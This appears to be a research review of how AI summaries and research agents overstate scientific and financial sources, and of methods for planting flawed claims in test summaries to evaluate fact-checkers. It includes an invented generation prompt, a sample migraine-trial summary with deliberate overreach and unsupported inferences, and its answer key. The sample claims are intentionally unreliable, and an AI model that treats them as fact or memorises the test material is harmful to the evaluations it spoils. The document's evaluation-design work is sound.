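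Three patterns recurred across systems. In "unsupported composition", an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. In one report, an agent listed three techniques for making models faster and claimed that combining them "ensures" fast responses, although the evidence only covered each technique separately. In "scope expansion", an agent turns a result from one setup into a general rule. In "premature closure", an agent presents a question as settled. For example, one agent wrote that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

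The scores are somewhat subjective. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims independently and gave the same score to 58% of them. GPT-5 matched the first researcher on 56% and was within one point on 93%. But the first researcher gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high, so more than a third of the "material" overstatements looked minor to the researcher. Other models scored much more harshly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the first researcher on just 19% of claims and gave higher scores on average. But all the judges ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

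### Is a broader summary a worse one?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the 2025 study, Grawitch argues that abstracts are too strict a standard for judging summaries. Authors keep abstracts brief, cautious and defensible, and save interpretation for the discussion section, where they routinely generalise much further. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpretation. On this view, a model that writes "the intervention reduces anxiety" where the abstract has "participants reported lower anxiety" may be doing what a summary should do. Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and didn't reliably get the same generalisations, but acknowledges that this tested only one article.

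Peters and Chin-Yee concede that science depends on generalising and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now, not just what happened to one sample. They didn't assess whether each broader conclusion was justified. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get a paper's conclusions no broader than the paper stated them, since its authors may have had reasons for not going further.

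Abstracts also may not be especially cautious. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of an article. In six of the eight journals, the weakest statement was in the discussion. The ratings came from one model and the journals from one publisher, and authors can state their main result carefully in the discussion while speculating freely about other things. Still, a summary that overstates an abstract could be even further from what the authors wrote in the discussion.

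The objection applies most strongly to treating the 2025 percentages as rates of misinformation, and less to a test of faithfulness, where the evaluator can choose the standard. Giving the checker the full article solves much of the problem, because the checker can then accept a generalisation that the authors argue for in the discussion. SmoothScore works this way, and its lowest score explicitly allows reasonable compression.

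### What an ordinary mixture of claims looks like

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how sound and faulty claims mix in a long document. The researchers had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings and earnings releases. The memos were created for the study, but they follow the format analysts use, and the instructions banned unsupported figures. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each one against the documents the agent had used.

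| Outcome | Share of claims, by agent |
|---|---|
| Verified | 37–47% |
| Partially verified | 27–42% |
| Not a factual claim that the program could check | 8–19% |
| Unverified | 5–11% |
| Refuted | 1.2–1.8% |

Claims that the documents contradict are rare. The "partially verified" group is far larger. The central statement of each claim in it has support, but the claim includes a value, qualifier, comparison or detail that the program couldn't fully establish. The 27–42% isn't a rate of overreach, since a partially verified claim may be accurate. But the table suggests that a checker reviewing such memos would spend much more time on partial support than on contradictions, so a test made only of contradictions would miss most of the difficult cases.

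Errors were also clustered. If each claim had the same independent chance *p* of being refuted, a memo with *n* claims would contain at least one refuted claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Codex, which averaged 63 claims per memo and had a 1.77% refutation rate, that probability is about 68%. The actual figure was 37%, because Codex's faulty memos contained three refuted claims on average while most of its memos had none. Across the four agents, 37% to 41% of memos had at least one refuted claim. Planting the same number of errors in every summary does not reproduce this pattern.

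Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200 "refuted" labels. The "verified" share is less certain because the preprint still has placeholders for that audit's results.

### Testing the proposed causes

AI summaries may sound surer than their sources partly because hedges are easy to cut when shortening a text. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, about half of those from several models were still surer. The researchers didn't control the lengths, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that shortening explains some of the effect and leaves a lot unexplained.

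The evidence on news style is better, because the researchers varied the request while keeping the model and the finding the same. When they asked for a newspaper sentence instead of a paraphrase, the share of changed sentences rose from 48% to 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 60% to 75% for Gemini. These models tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have" and use verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "we find", and its share rose only from 37.5% to 44%. News style still had an effect after the researchers accounted for length and similarity of meaning.

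Models may have learned this style from people. For example, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which announced the 2025 study, overstates the result. It says the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the researchers measured whether conclusions were broader than the originals, not whether they were inaccurate, and the 73% came from the worst model with one particular prompt. Still, imitation of ordinary journalism can't easily explain the whole effect. When GPT-5.4 mini compared real news sentences with the same scientific findings, it detected a change in certainty in only 24% of them. The comparison with the models' 44% to 75% is rough, because journalists have other information and other goals.

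Most agents rarely open the pages they cite. In its reports on one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. An agent that sees only a snippet can't report a limitation the snippet leaves out. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret, because their search tool returns encrypted text and nobody outside Anthropic can see how much of each page the model read. The two systems with the fewest overstated claims, Luna and Sol, opened more pages than the Claude models did. But QUEST opened the most and did badly, possibly because a second model reads each page for it and passes on only the extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for.

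Singha Roy and colleagues tested this cause directly by giving Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents their original reports had cited. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. These results support this cause, but reading the full text alone had a modest effect.

Questions that assume one option is better may also encourage overstatement. The researchers noticed more smoothing in answers to questions like "which appears more promising and why?", where an agent has to pick a side and justify it. They saw something similar with requests for an overview of a topic. This is only an impression from reading the reports, as they didn't run an experiment that asked the same question with and without that assumption.

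Training is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test from outside a company. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that models learn to supply them. Their own evidence is thin. ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, and they take this as a hint that further tuning makes the problem worse. Belem and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that models began to favour emphatic wording after training on human preferences, and that the preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. But that research was about answering questions, and a model writing a summary could simply keep its source's wording.

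In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of training, comparing models fine-tuned on scientific publications with the general models they were built from. When writing short paragraphs about scientific topics, the fine-tuned models worded their claims more assertively overall, even though they tended to assign lower probabilities to the words they chose. The difference in wording was very small, for example 4.77 against 4.82 on a six-point scale for one pair of models. The scoring tool also comes from the same 2021 project as the one that barely distinguished "suggested" from "strongly support". At most, the study shows that training can make wording more assertive without making the model more certain. It doesn't show that rewards for confidence make summaries overstate their sources.

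Two other explanations have little support. Belem and colleagues asked the models for their views on the scientific findings and found no meaningful correlation with the changes in certainty, which is evidence against the idea that models strengthen claims they already "believe". Random word choice doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the models changed certainty more often, and mostly upwards, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for scope in older models, where temperature 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Their advice to lower the temperature may be out of date, or it may help with scope but not certainty.

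### Does asking for accuracy help?

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that when they told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion almost doubled compared with a plain request. DeepSeek introduced such conclusions in 67 of 100 summaries, up from 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 14 to 8. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracies worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

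Newer models respond better to instructions. Belem and colleagues added three to their prompts, one after another: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the level of certainty. With all three, the average share of news rewrites that changed in certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but only the third made them roughly equally common. The instructions were therefore better at removing the bias towards confidence than at preserving the certainty of each sentence.

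Whether an instruction helps or backfires probably depends on the age of the model, not just on how specific the instruction is. The first two instructions in the 2026 study were fairly general, and they helped too. The studies also measured different things, certainty in one and generic statements, tense and recommendations in the other.

The largest improvement came from combining instructions with reading. Singha Roy and colleagues told agents to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid building stronger conclusions out of separate findings, and use conclusive language only where the sources warrant it. They tried this both with ordinary web search and with the full documents. The percentages below are claims that scored 3 or more:

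| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions had little effect on Luna without the documents, presumably because an agent that hasn't seen a study's limitations can only guess which caveats to add. Sonnet benefited more from instructions alone, perhaps because its original wording was stronger, so just toning it down was an improvement.

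The scores call for caution because the instructions closely match what SmoothScore penalises. SmoothScore also has no penalty for being too vague, so an agent could do well by hedging everything. Still, at least some of the changes were real corrections. In a report on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks, an agent first wrote that protection for important parameters should be soft, "not permanently frozen". With the documents and instructions, it made the less sweeping but more informative claim that freezing is one of several workable methods, which the evidence supported.

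### Summaries that understate

Models sometimes err by sounding less sure than their sources. In the news task, the full-size GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31% of its rewrites and raised it in 15%. Another rewrite changed "recommended" to "it is suggested" in advice about longer exercise sessions. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their study narrowed a general conclusion in 0% to 7% of summaries, and that the older Claude 2 narrowed conclusions slightly more often than it broadened them.

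Understatement is easy to overlook in a test with planted claims. If a trial showed that a drug reduced migraine days, most checkers would pass the claim that it "may have" reduced them, because the weaker claim needs less evidence. But that wording could lead a reader to think the trial was inconclusive.

Cautious wording can also be plainly false. Luo and colleagues found 132 statements in Codex's memos that wrongly described a figure in the documents as undisclosed. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex called comparable sales growth "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release reported a 0.8% increase. A checker that mostly looks for exaggeration could easily miss this error, because the sentence sounds like an admission that the source lacks the figure.

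## How do evaluators get a model to write a flawed summary on purpose?

No published evaluation appears to ask for all three kinds of claim in one summary, so an evaluator has to build a procedure from methods that researchers developed for related purposes. The four main options are to request the whole flawed summary in one prompt, have a model write the claims separately and then join them, introduce flaws into a faithful summary, or withhold part of the source and let the model fill the gap.

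| Method | What the evaluator decides | What the model decides | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole summary | The mixture of claims | Which findings to distort, and all the wording | The model's own record |
| Claims written separately | The category and position of each claim | The wording of each claim | The prompt that produced the claim |
| Edits to a faithful summary | Which sentence to change, and how | The replacement words | The editing instruction |
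| Withheld evidence | What to leave out | Whether to make an error at all | A person who compares the summary with the full source |

### Asking for everything at once

*LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the one-prompt method. It tested how well language models understand very long documents in English and Arabic. In one of its four tasks, a model had to read a book and then sort the claims in a short paragraph about it into true and false. There were 400 of these paragraphs in each language, and the English books averaged almost 58,000 words.

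GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs. Some of the books were too long for it, so it first worked through those in pieces, adding to a running summary. The researchers then told it to write a coherent paragraph of up to five sentences, each making a true or false claim, and to make the claims hard for even an expert to judge. False claims had to be partly true. The model also had to list the true and false claims separately and write a corrected version of the paragraph.

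One sample paragraph, about magazine editing, opens with the claim that the writers who most readily welcome an editor's suggestions are "always" those the editor can leave to work alone. If the book says this only of some contributors, the word "always" turns a supported claim into overreach.

An evaluator would have to change two things in *LC-Eval* to get the three-part mixture. Its only labels are "true" and "false", so an exaggeration gets the same label as a flat contradiction. It also didn't allow the model to add people, things or relationships from outside the passage. That rule makes sense if false claims are supposed to be clearly false, but it excludes most unsupported inferences. For example, the claim that migraine patients missed fewer days of work would break the rule, because the trial report contains nothing about work.

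Writing a corrected paragraph as well as the flawed one is a practice worth adopting. The two cover the same topics in much the same style, so an evaluator can give the checker both and see whether it still raises objections once the faults are gone.

### Writing the claims separately

In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) had GPT-4o write supported claims and then turn them into faulty ones. Their sources were medical papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories. GPT-4o shortened each document to at most 1,000 words and extracted facts, each of which had to make sense on its own. It also had to explain how the document supported each fact.

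Two more prompts took these facts one at a time. In one, the researchers asked for a plausible variant with a detail the document didn't support, and told the model not to contradict the document outright. For the migraine trial, a suitable variant would be "The drug group averaged 2.1 fewer migraine days a month, with most of the improvement in the first few weeks." In the other, they asked for a version that the document contradicted, made by reversing the statement, changing who or what it was about, or corrupting its logic, for example by swapping cause and effect. If the requested error didn't suit the fact, the model could answer that it wasn't possible. This is sensible, since a model forced to make the error will probably produce something strained.

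This set has no prompt for overreach, but evaluators could easily add one that asks for the same fact with wider scope or greater certainty. The method's main advantage is that the label comes from the prompt, so the model never has to decide which sentences in its own paragraph are faulty.

Claims made this way can be simple, so Elaraby and Maheswari also tried two ways of making them more complex. They had GPT-4o extract either a chain of up to three linked facts or an argument with its supporting and opposing points, and combine them into one claim. A simple claim from a report on US senators' office budgets was that staff pay makes up about 90% of spending. The version based on an argument resembles many sentences in real summaries. It adds that staff pay is consistently the largest category, even though the other categories and overall funding vary.

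The researchers made the synthetic claims to test whether they are useful for training checkers, and the results were mixed. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of relevant claims a checker finds with the share of its picks that are correct. After training, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.77 to as much as 0.82 on new claims from the same process. On a separate set of claims about financial reports, it improved from 0.55 to 0.65 when the training data combined the synthetic claims with an existing human-written collection. Qwen 2.5 7B started higher but fell from 0.86 to about 0.8 on the synthetic claims, and it also did worse on the financial ones. GPT-4o often rated the models' explanations of their verdicts higher after training, even when the verdicts themselves improved little.

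Training on both unverifiable and contradictory claims generally worked better than training on unverifiable claims alone. This suggests that skill with one kind of fault doesn't fully transfer to another, which is a reason to plant several kinds in test summaries.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) applied a similar method to law. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses about what the court decided. Almost all of these notes cite a case in support of something, so a collection of real ones would contain very few faulty claims. The researchers instead picked 180 real notes as examples of the style and had a model write 849 supported claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. From each supported claim, they derived an average of about two claims that the decision refutes and one that it neither supports nor refutes, bringing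 the total to 3,396.

They used seven recipes for the faulty claims, and two of them are close to what a flawed summary needs. One alters a condition, for example by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", which is a neat way to inflate scope. The other inserts a plausible detail that the decision leaves out, such as the length of a sentence or the name of the trial judge. (A judge's name is more of a baseless guess than an inference, since nothing in the decision points to it.)

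Demir and Canbaz always gave the model the full decision when asking it to write a faulty claim, to keep the claims on topic and in the judge's own vocabulary. This should also prevent some labelling errors, because a model that is given only the original claim, or only a summary of the source, may add a "missing" detail that is actually in the full text.

Neither team had to join the claims into a summary, because they gave their checkers one claim at a time. A summary made of eight independent sentences reads badly, with the same nouns repeated in each. A model could smooth them out, but Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of sentences they are only supposed to paraphrase. A smoothing step could therefore remove the hedge from a supported claim or add one to a claim meant as overreach. It is safer to let the model add only linking words and pronouns, and then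 have a script compare each sentence with the original.

### Damaging a faithful summary

Researchers used to rely on people to write flawed summaries. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to make one small edit to a news summary so that it no longer matched the article. For example, in a summary about English football clubs trying to fill their quota of homegrown players, a worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign". Since the rest of the summary stays the same, any difference between a checker's scores for the two versions must come from the error.

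For 100 of the summaries, the researchers assigned each worker one of seven error types. For another 100, workers could introduce any error they liked. About 16% of the assigned edits were the wrong type. A common mistake was using a word from the article when the task called for something the article didn't contain. Another worker, assigned an error of time, duration or place, changed the value of a cocaine shipment from $105 million to $250 million.

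In the free edits, the writers chose which error to introduce. Of the 196 that the researchers collected, 90 altered a person, thing or quantity and only one created a misleading pronoun or reference, compared with 98 of the assigned edits. Language models presumably also produce some kinds of error more often than others, so an evaluator who just asks for "some errors" may keep getting the same few kinds.

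The automatic scoring methods of the time had trouble detecting these small edits. They scored between 50% and 70% on a measure where 50% is no better than guessing, compared with 70% to 84% on existing collections of model-written summaries.

In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) had models make the edits instead, to produce training data for checkers in several languages. A model first wrote a faithful summary of a how-to article. The researchers then gave it each sentence with a prompt for one of five types of error: a wrong subject, a wrong action or object, wrong circumstances, a wrong connection between clauses, or material on a topic the article doesn't discuss.

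For the first three types, the model had to break the sentence into its grammatical parts, write down its planned change, and then alter only the relevant part. The prompt for circumstances is the most relevant to overreach because it lists modality, which covers words like "may" and "must", among the things to change. But it also lists place, time, manner and direction, so a model can satisfy the prompt by moving an event to another city. An evaluator who wants overreach should ask only for a change of modality.

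*InFi-Check* has a prompt of this narrower kind. It has the model find a sentence with speculative wording, such as "might" or "predicted", and rewrite the speculation as fact. For example, "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another prompt has the model shorten a phrase until its meaning changes, for example by cutting "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Not every shortened phrase is an error, so a model then checks in two stages that the new wording is wrong. The speculation prompt needs a hedge to remove, so it would work well on a company's earnings forecast but produce little from a report that mostly states measurements.

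Alfano and colleagues also tried damaging the source instead of the summary. The model wrote a version of the article with contradictory instructions, then summarised that version faithfully. The resulting summary was fluent and internally consistent but unfaithful to the original article. With a small model, this was more effective than inserting errors into individual sentences, which Qwen 2.5 7B struggled to do. A checker trained on that model's sentence edits improved by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 10.6 when the model damaged the source. When the larger Qwen 2.5 72B made the sentence edits, the improvement was 9.6 points. These figures measure how useful the errors were as training data, so they don't show which method makes the better test. It seems plausible that a small model can write a faithful summary more easily than it can make one precise mistake.

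Damaging the source to produce overreach also introduces other errors. If a model rewrites the migraine report as a year-long trial with thousands of participants, its summary will sound as confident as intended, but it will also contain false numbers. A checker could flag the numbers without noticing the overconfidence.

### Leaving evidence out

Evaluators can avoid the false numbers by removing the limitations from the source before the model summarizes it. The precedent is PsiloQA, a semi-natural benchmark that Belikova and Rykov describe. Its makers withheld the text that models needed for their answers.

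For the migraine trial, an evaluator could delete the trial's length and the authors' request for longer trials from the model's copy of the report, ask for an ordinary summary, and give the checker the full report. The model might then write that the drug reduces migraine days, without mentioning any doubts about how long the effect lasts. An evaluator can also create a gap by asking for something the report doesn't cover, such as the drug's effect on daily life. The model then has to either admit that the report doesn't discuss this or make something up.

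When evaluators withhold evidence, the model still attempts a good summary, so nothing in its wording should reveal a deliberate fault. But the model may not err. It could mention the gap or write a cautious summary. Missing text also seems to have a fairly modest effect, judging by Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment with full documents. Evaluators will therefore probably need to produce and label many summaries.

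### An illustrative prompt

The prompt below is an invented example. It applies the one-prompt method to the report of the migraine trial, in which 120 adults took either a drug or a placebo for 12 weeks.

> Summarise the attached trial report for a general reader in eight sentences, with one claim in each. Four claims must be supported, meaning that the report states or entails them at the strength you give them. Keep any hedges they need. Two must be unsupported inferences, meaning plausible next steps that the report neither states nor entails. Hedge one and state the other as fact. Two must be overreach. Make a finding from the report broader in one claim and more certain in the other, removing any hedge that would limit the claim and changing nothing else. Do not contradict the report. Scatter the faulty claims through the summary, which should read like an ordinary one, with nothing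 in the wording or tone to show which claims are weak. In a separate file, list each claim with its category and what you changed or added.

A model might write this summary:

> People with migraine have about two fewer migraine days a month on this drug. Researchers assigned 120 adults at random to the drug or a placebo. Over 12 weeks, the drug group averaged 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group. They also needed fewer painkillers. Over the whole trial, the difference in migraine days came to about six. That may have meant fewer missed days of work. The trial proved that the drug reduced participants' migraine days. The researchers are calling for longer trials.

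The separate record would look like this:

| Claim | Intended label | What the generator changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| About two fewer migraine days for people with migraine | Overreach | Extended the result from the participants to everyone with migraine |
| Random assignment of 120 adults | Supported claim | Nothing |
| 2.1 fewer migraine days a month in the drug group | Supported claim | Nothing |
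| Fewer painkillers | Unsupported inference | Added an effect the report doesn't mention, as a fact |
| A difference of about six days | Supported claim | Calculated it from the monthly figure |
| Fewer missed days of work | Unsupported inference | Added an effect the report doesn't mention, with a hedge |
| Proof that the drug reduced migraine days | Overreach | Raised the certainty |
| Call for longer trials | Supported claim | Nothing |

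The summary's first sentence doesn't quite follow the prompt, because it changes both the tense and the scope. Real generators also make mistakes like this.

### What the instructions are for

The prompt defines the three categories because a model won't necessarily use the evaluator's definitions otherwise. Given only the category names, it might well label "They also needed fewer painkillers" as overreach.

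Stating the numbers lets the evaluator quickly check that the summary contains what they asked for. The one-claim-per-sentence rule makes scoring simpler but the summary somewhat less realistic. An ordinary summary would probably combine the third and fourth sentences of the example, and a checker would then have to notice which half of a long sentence lacks support.

The ban on signalling matters because a model instructed to write a faulty claim may write it differently from a sound one. It might use dramatic adjectives, become vague, or put all the faulty claims at the end. A checker could then learn to identify faulty claims by their style without reading the source.

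Hedges are the hardest part to get right. A model asked for an unsupported claim can add "may", which often makes the claim too weak for anyone to object to. *MetaSumPerceiver* (2024), a project on summarising evidence for fact-checking, addresses this in its prompt for claims that a news summary neither supports nor contradicts, which tells the model to avoid words like "may" and "could" and to state things as fact. But if every faulty claim in a test is blunt and every sound one is hedged, a checker can get a perfect score by marking every claim without a hedge as faulty. The illustrative prompt therefore asks for one hedged inference, and the sound claims about the trial's design and results need no hedge.

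For overreach, it helps to imitate how models remove hedges without being asked. In Utrecht University's example, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective". The second version is shorter and reads naturally, so it makes a good planted claim, unlike "The treatment is a miracle cure".

Without the ban on contradictions, the model could make the easiest change, such as turning 2.1 days into 3.1. A checker can catch that by comparing figures, so the evaluator learns nothing about how it handles inflated claims. The boundary between inflation and contradiction isn't always clear. A model might write "The trial settled whether the drug works in the long run" to inflate certainty, but this also contradicts the authors, who want longer trials to find that out.

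### Choices that affect the result

Published test sets contain many planted faults. Elaraby and Maheswari's has five equal groups of 500 claims, and only one group is supported. *InFi-Check* makes nine faulty versions of each text and keeps one clean one. Balanced groups like these give the evaluator enough examples of each error to compare. But if every summary in a test has exactly four faults, a human reviewer may notice the pattern and stop reading after finding the fourth. It is better to vary the number and include some summaries with no faults. In Luo and colleagues' investment memos, for example, refuted claims were concentrated in a minority of the documents. The evaluator should draw the numbers at random with a script and put them in the prompt. Jubair and colleagues let GPT-4o decide the split between true and false claims, which is simpler but means that the model's tendencies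 determine the proportions.

Using one model to write all the flawed summaries keeps the style constant, so differences between categories are less likely to come from differences in writing. It also limits the test to the kinds of mistakes that model produces. GPT-4o wrote the claims in *SynClaimEval* and then scored 0.97 on them as a checker, against 0.71 on a collection of sentences from ordinary AI summaries. Most of this gap probably comes from the *SynClaimEval* claims being easier for every checker, since GPT-4o mini's score also fell from 0.93 to 0.71 and Qwen's from 0.86 to 0.67. GPT-4o may also have an advantage in checking claims it wrote itself. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs to test every checker on claims from several generators.

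If the evaluator doesn't specify where errors should go, a model may put accurate background first and faulty claims later, which would reward a checker for distrusting the second half of every summary. An evaluator can specify which sentences should be faulty, or shuffle claims written separately, although shuffling tends to ruin the flow. Where the evidence appears in the source also matters, particularly in long documents. For a different task in *LC-Eval*, Jubair and colleagues drew 60% of their passages from the middle of a document, 20% from near the beginning and 20% from near the end. The same approach would stop a generator from taking all its material from the first page.

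To make the errors subtle, Jubair and colleagues asked GPT-4o for claims with a difficulty of 97 to 100 on a scale of 1 to 100. There is no reason to think that a model can distinguish a 97 from a 92, so this probably works as an emphatic way of asking for hard claims. Their instruction to make false claims partly true is more useful because it describes how to make a claim hard. Instructions to widen the group a claim covers by one step, or to replace "suggests" with "shows", are more specific still. However, a distortion can become so slight that careful readers no longer agree it is one.

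When a single prompt produces the summary, it is convenient to have the model label its own claims, since only the model has access to what it intended. However, the labels are reliable only if the model can report its intentions accurately. In Alfano and colleagues' prompts and in *InFi-Check*, the model writes the plan before the sentence, so the evaluator can compare the plan with the finished claim. If the model lists the labels afterwards, it may be rationalising. Either way, the evaluator has to keep the labels in a separate file, because a stray category name in the summary would reveal the answer to the fact-checker.

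### What a whole summary gains and loses

A summary written in one go is closer to what checkers and reviewers see in practice, because the faulty claims build on the accurate ones around them. In the illustration, "That may have meant fewer missed days of work" follows so naturally from the six-day difference that a reader could easily mistake it for one of the results. Written separately, it would have to be something like "Participants in the drug group may have missed fewer days of work", and readers would be more likely to check whether anyone measured that.

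The same connections make the claims harder to control, because neighbouring sentences can change what a claim means. After "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults", many readers would rightly take "the drug cut migraine days" to describe what happened in the trial. At the top of a summary, the same words look more like a general statement about the drug. A later caveat can also change how a claim is read. The call for longer trials at the end of the illustration softens "proved" in the sentence before it, so a lenient reviewer might let that claim pass. Evaluators should decide in advance whether a claim has to be accurate on its own or whether the rest of the summary can qualify it.

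It is also hard to tell why a checker missed an error. If it accepts the opening sentence of the illustration, the cause could be the wider scope, the present tense, the rounded number, or the accurate figure two sentences later that seems to confirm it. Minimal edits like those Ma and colleagues collected would narrow this down, because the two versions differ in only one way. An evaluator with the budget for both could run the main test on whole summaries, then make edited pairs from the claims that checkers miss most often.

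## How is it checked that planted claims are what they were meant to be?

Evaluators check whether planted claims match their intended labels by having people or other models label the claims again without seeing the answer key. They also test whether a program that never sees the source can guess the labels from the claims' wording.

### How claims miss their labels

Suppose an evaluator asks the generator for an unsupported inference about the migraine trial. The generator might instead write "People on the drug did better than people on the placebo", which follows from the report. If asked for overreach, it might write "The drug reduced migraine days among the participants", which is accurate.

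A claim can also match its label and still be useless if a checker hardly needs the source text to find it suspicious. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had GPT-4o add outside facts to summaries of customer-support chats in the travel industry. One of the resulting sentences, for example, gives the price of a booking in Canadian dollars and adds that this is roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14.

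Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, measured how often models write sentences that fit the intended label. They gave four models the instructions that crowd workers had followed to build SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each image caption, the writer produces one sentence that is definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. The researchers then checked 300 sentences from each writer by hand. The table shows how often their judgments matched the intended label.

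| Writer | Definitely true | Might be true | Definitely false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 87% | 95% | 96% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 99% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73% | 98% | 98% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 91% | 90% | 83.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 62% | 90% | 79% | 77.0% |

Every model did worst at writing the sentences that were supposed to be true. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, an evaluator who checks only the claims meant to be faulty may miss the kind that most often goes wrong.

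Some models have trouble producing the error. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three models debate maths and science problems, with one told to argue for a wrong answer, in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Compliance differed by model family. The gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 adversaries complied most reliably, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer in 189 of 786 attempts (24%). It reached the length limit each time, in about half the cases because it kept re-checking the problem. This isn't quite a refusal rate, since a longer limit might have helped.

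Gemini failed at least once on 66 problems, and on 61 of those it failed in all three runs, so asking again would rarely help. Dropping those problems changes what the test covers. For some analyses, Nilayam and colleagues kept only the problems on which the adversary had started with a wrong answer. This made little difference to the Gemini results, though they could know that only by running the analysis both ways.

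Complicated instructions may cause a different problem. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two small Llama models 2,000 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of instruction to answer badly. With a vague instruction, accuracy fell from 38% to 30% for one model and from 41% to 33% for the other, and both still did better on easier questions. The most elaborate instruction told the models to work out the likely correct answer and then avoid it. With that instruction, one model chose option I 99.9% of the time and the other 87.4%. Both also chose option I when given only the answer format and no question.

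Cacioli tested only one two-step instruction, on two models with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may follow such instructions well. But a prompt for a deliberately imperfect summary has many more than two steps. A generator could satisfy it mechanically, for example by putting "proves" in every claim meant to overreach. The labels would still be correct, so checking them wouldn't reveal this pattern.

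To control the proportion of faulty sentences, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o alter sentences one at a time, then swapped one to five of the altered sentences into five-sentence summaries.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose an evaluator plants 200 claims that are meant to overreach, but the source supports 20 of them. A perfect checker flags the other 180. Scored against the intended labels, it has a recall of 180/200, or 90%, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the checker missed one in ten overreaching claims.

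More generally:

measured recall = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *f*

Here *m* is the share of planted claims that are really supported, *r* is the checker's true recall, and *f* is how often it flags these mislabelled claims. If *m* is 10%, a checker with an *r* of 90% and an *f* of 2% scores 81.2%, while one that flags too readily, with an *r* of 88% and an *f* of 30%, scores 82.2%. Wrong labels can therefore make the worse checker score higher.

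Mislabelled supported claims distort the false alarm rate in the same way. If 16 of 100 "supported" claims are really unsupported, as with GPT-4's "definitely true" sentences, a perfect checker appears to have a false alarm rate of 16%. The evaluator might then make the checker less strict, which would worsen it.

Labels can also be wrong because the generator and the checker had different rules. Jing and colleagues used property descriptions written by another model, which was allowed to use expressive adjectives of its own. Their scoring instructions, however, penalised adjectives with no basis in the source, so checkers that followed the instructions marked down descriptions that were supposed to get top marks.

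### Relabelling without the answer key

The most direct safeguard is to have people label every claim by checking it against the source, without seeing the intended label, the generator's notes or the requested proportions. Someone who knows that a claim was meant as overreach will tend to find a reason to call it that.

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, checked part of a benchmark of 646 pairs of medical answers. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other contains an error that GPT-4o introduced, usually by changing a word or two. For example, it changed "with" to "without" in a statement about increased mortality in people with head injuries. Three people with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs in random order, without seeing the labels. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.42, and the researchers had to settle 73 disputed pairs.

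Much of the disagreement arose because the passage shown to the annotators didn't include the fact that contradicted the false answer. When the researchers checked the full source documents, they confirmed an error in 85.8% of the 120 pairs. Most of the rest were plausible additions that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted. *MedFabric* still counts these as hallucinations, but in a test with three categories they would lower the measured recall for one category and be missing from another.

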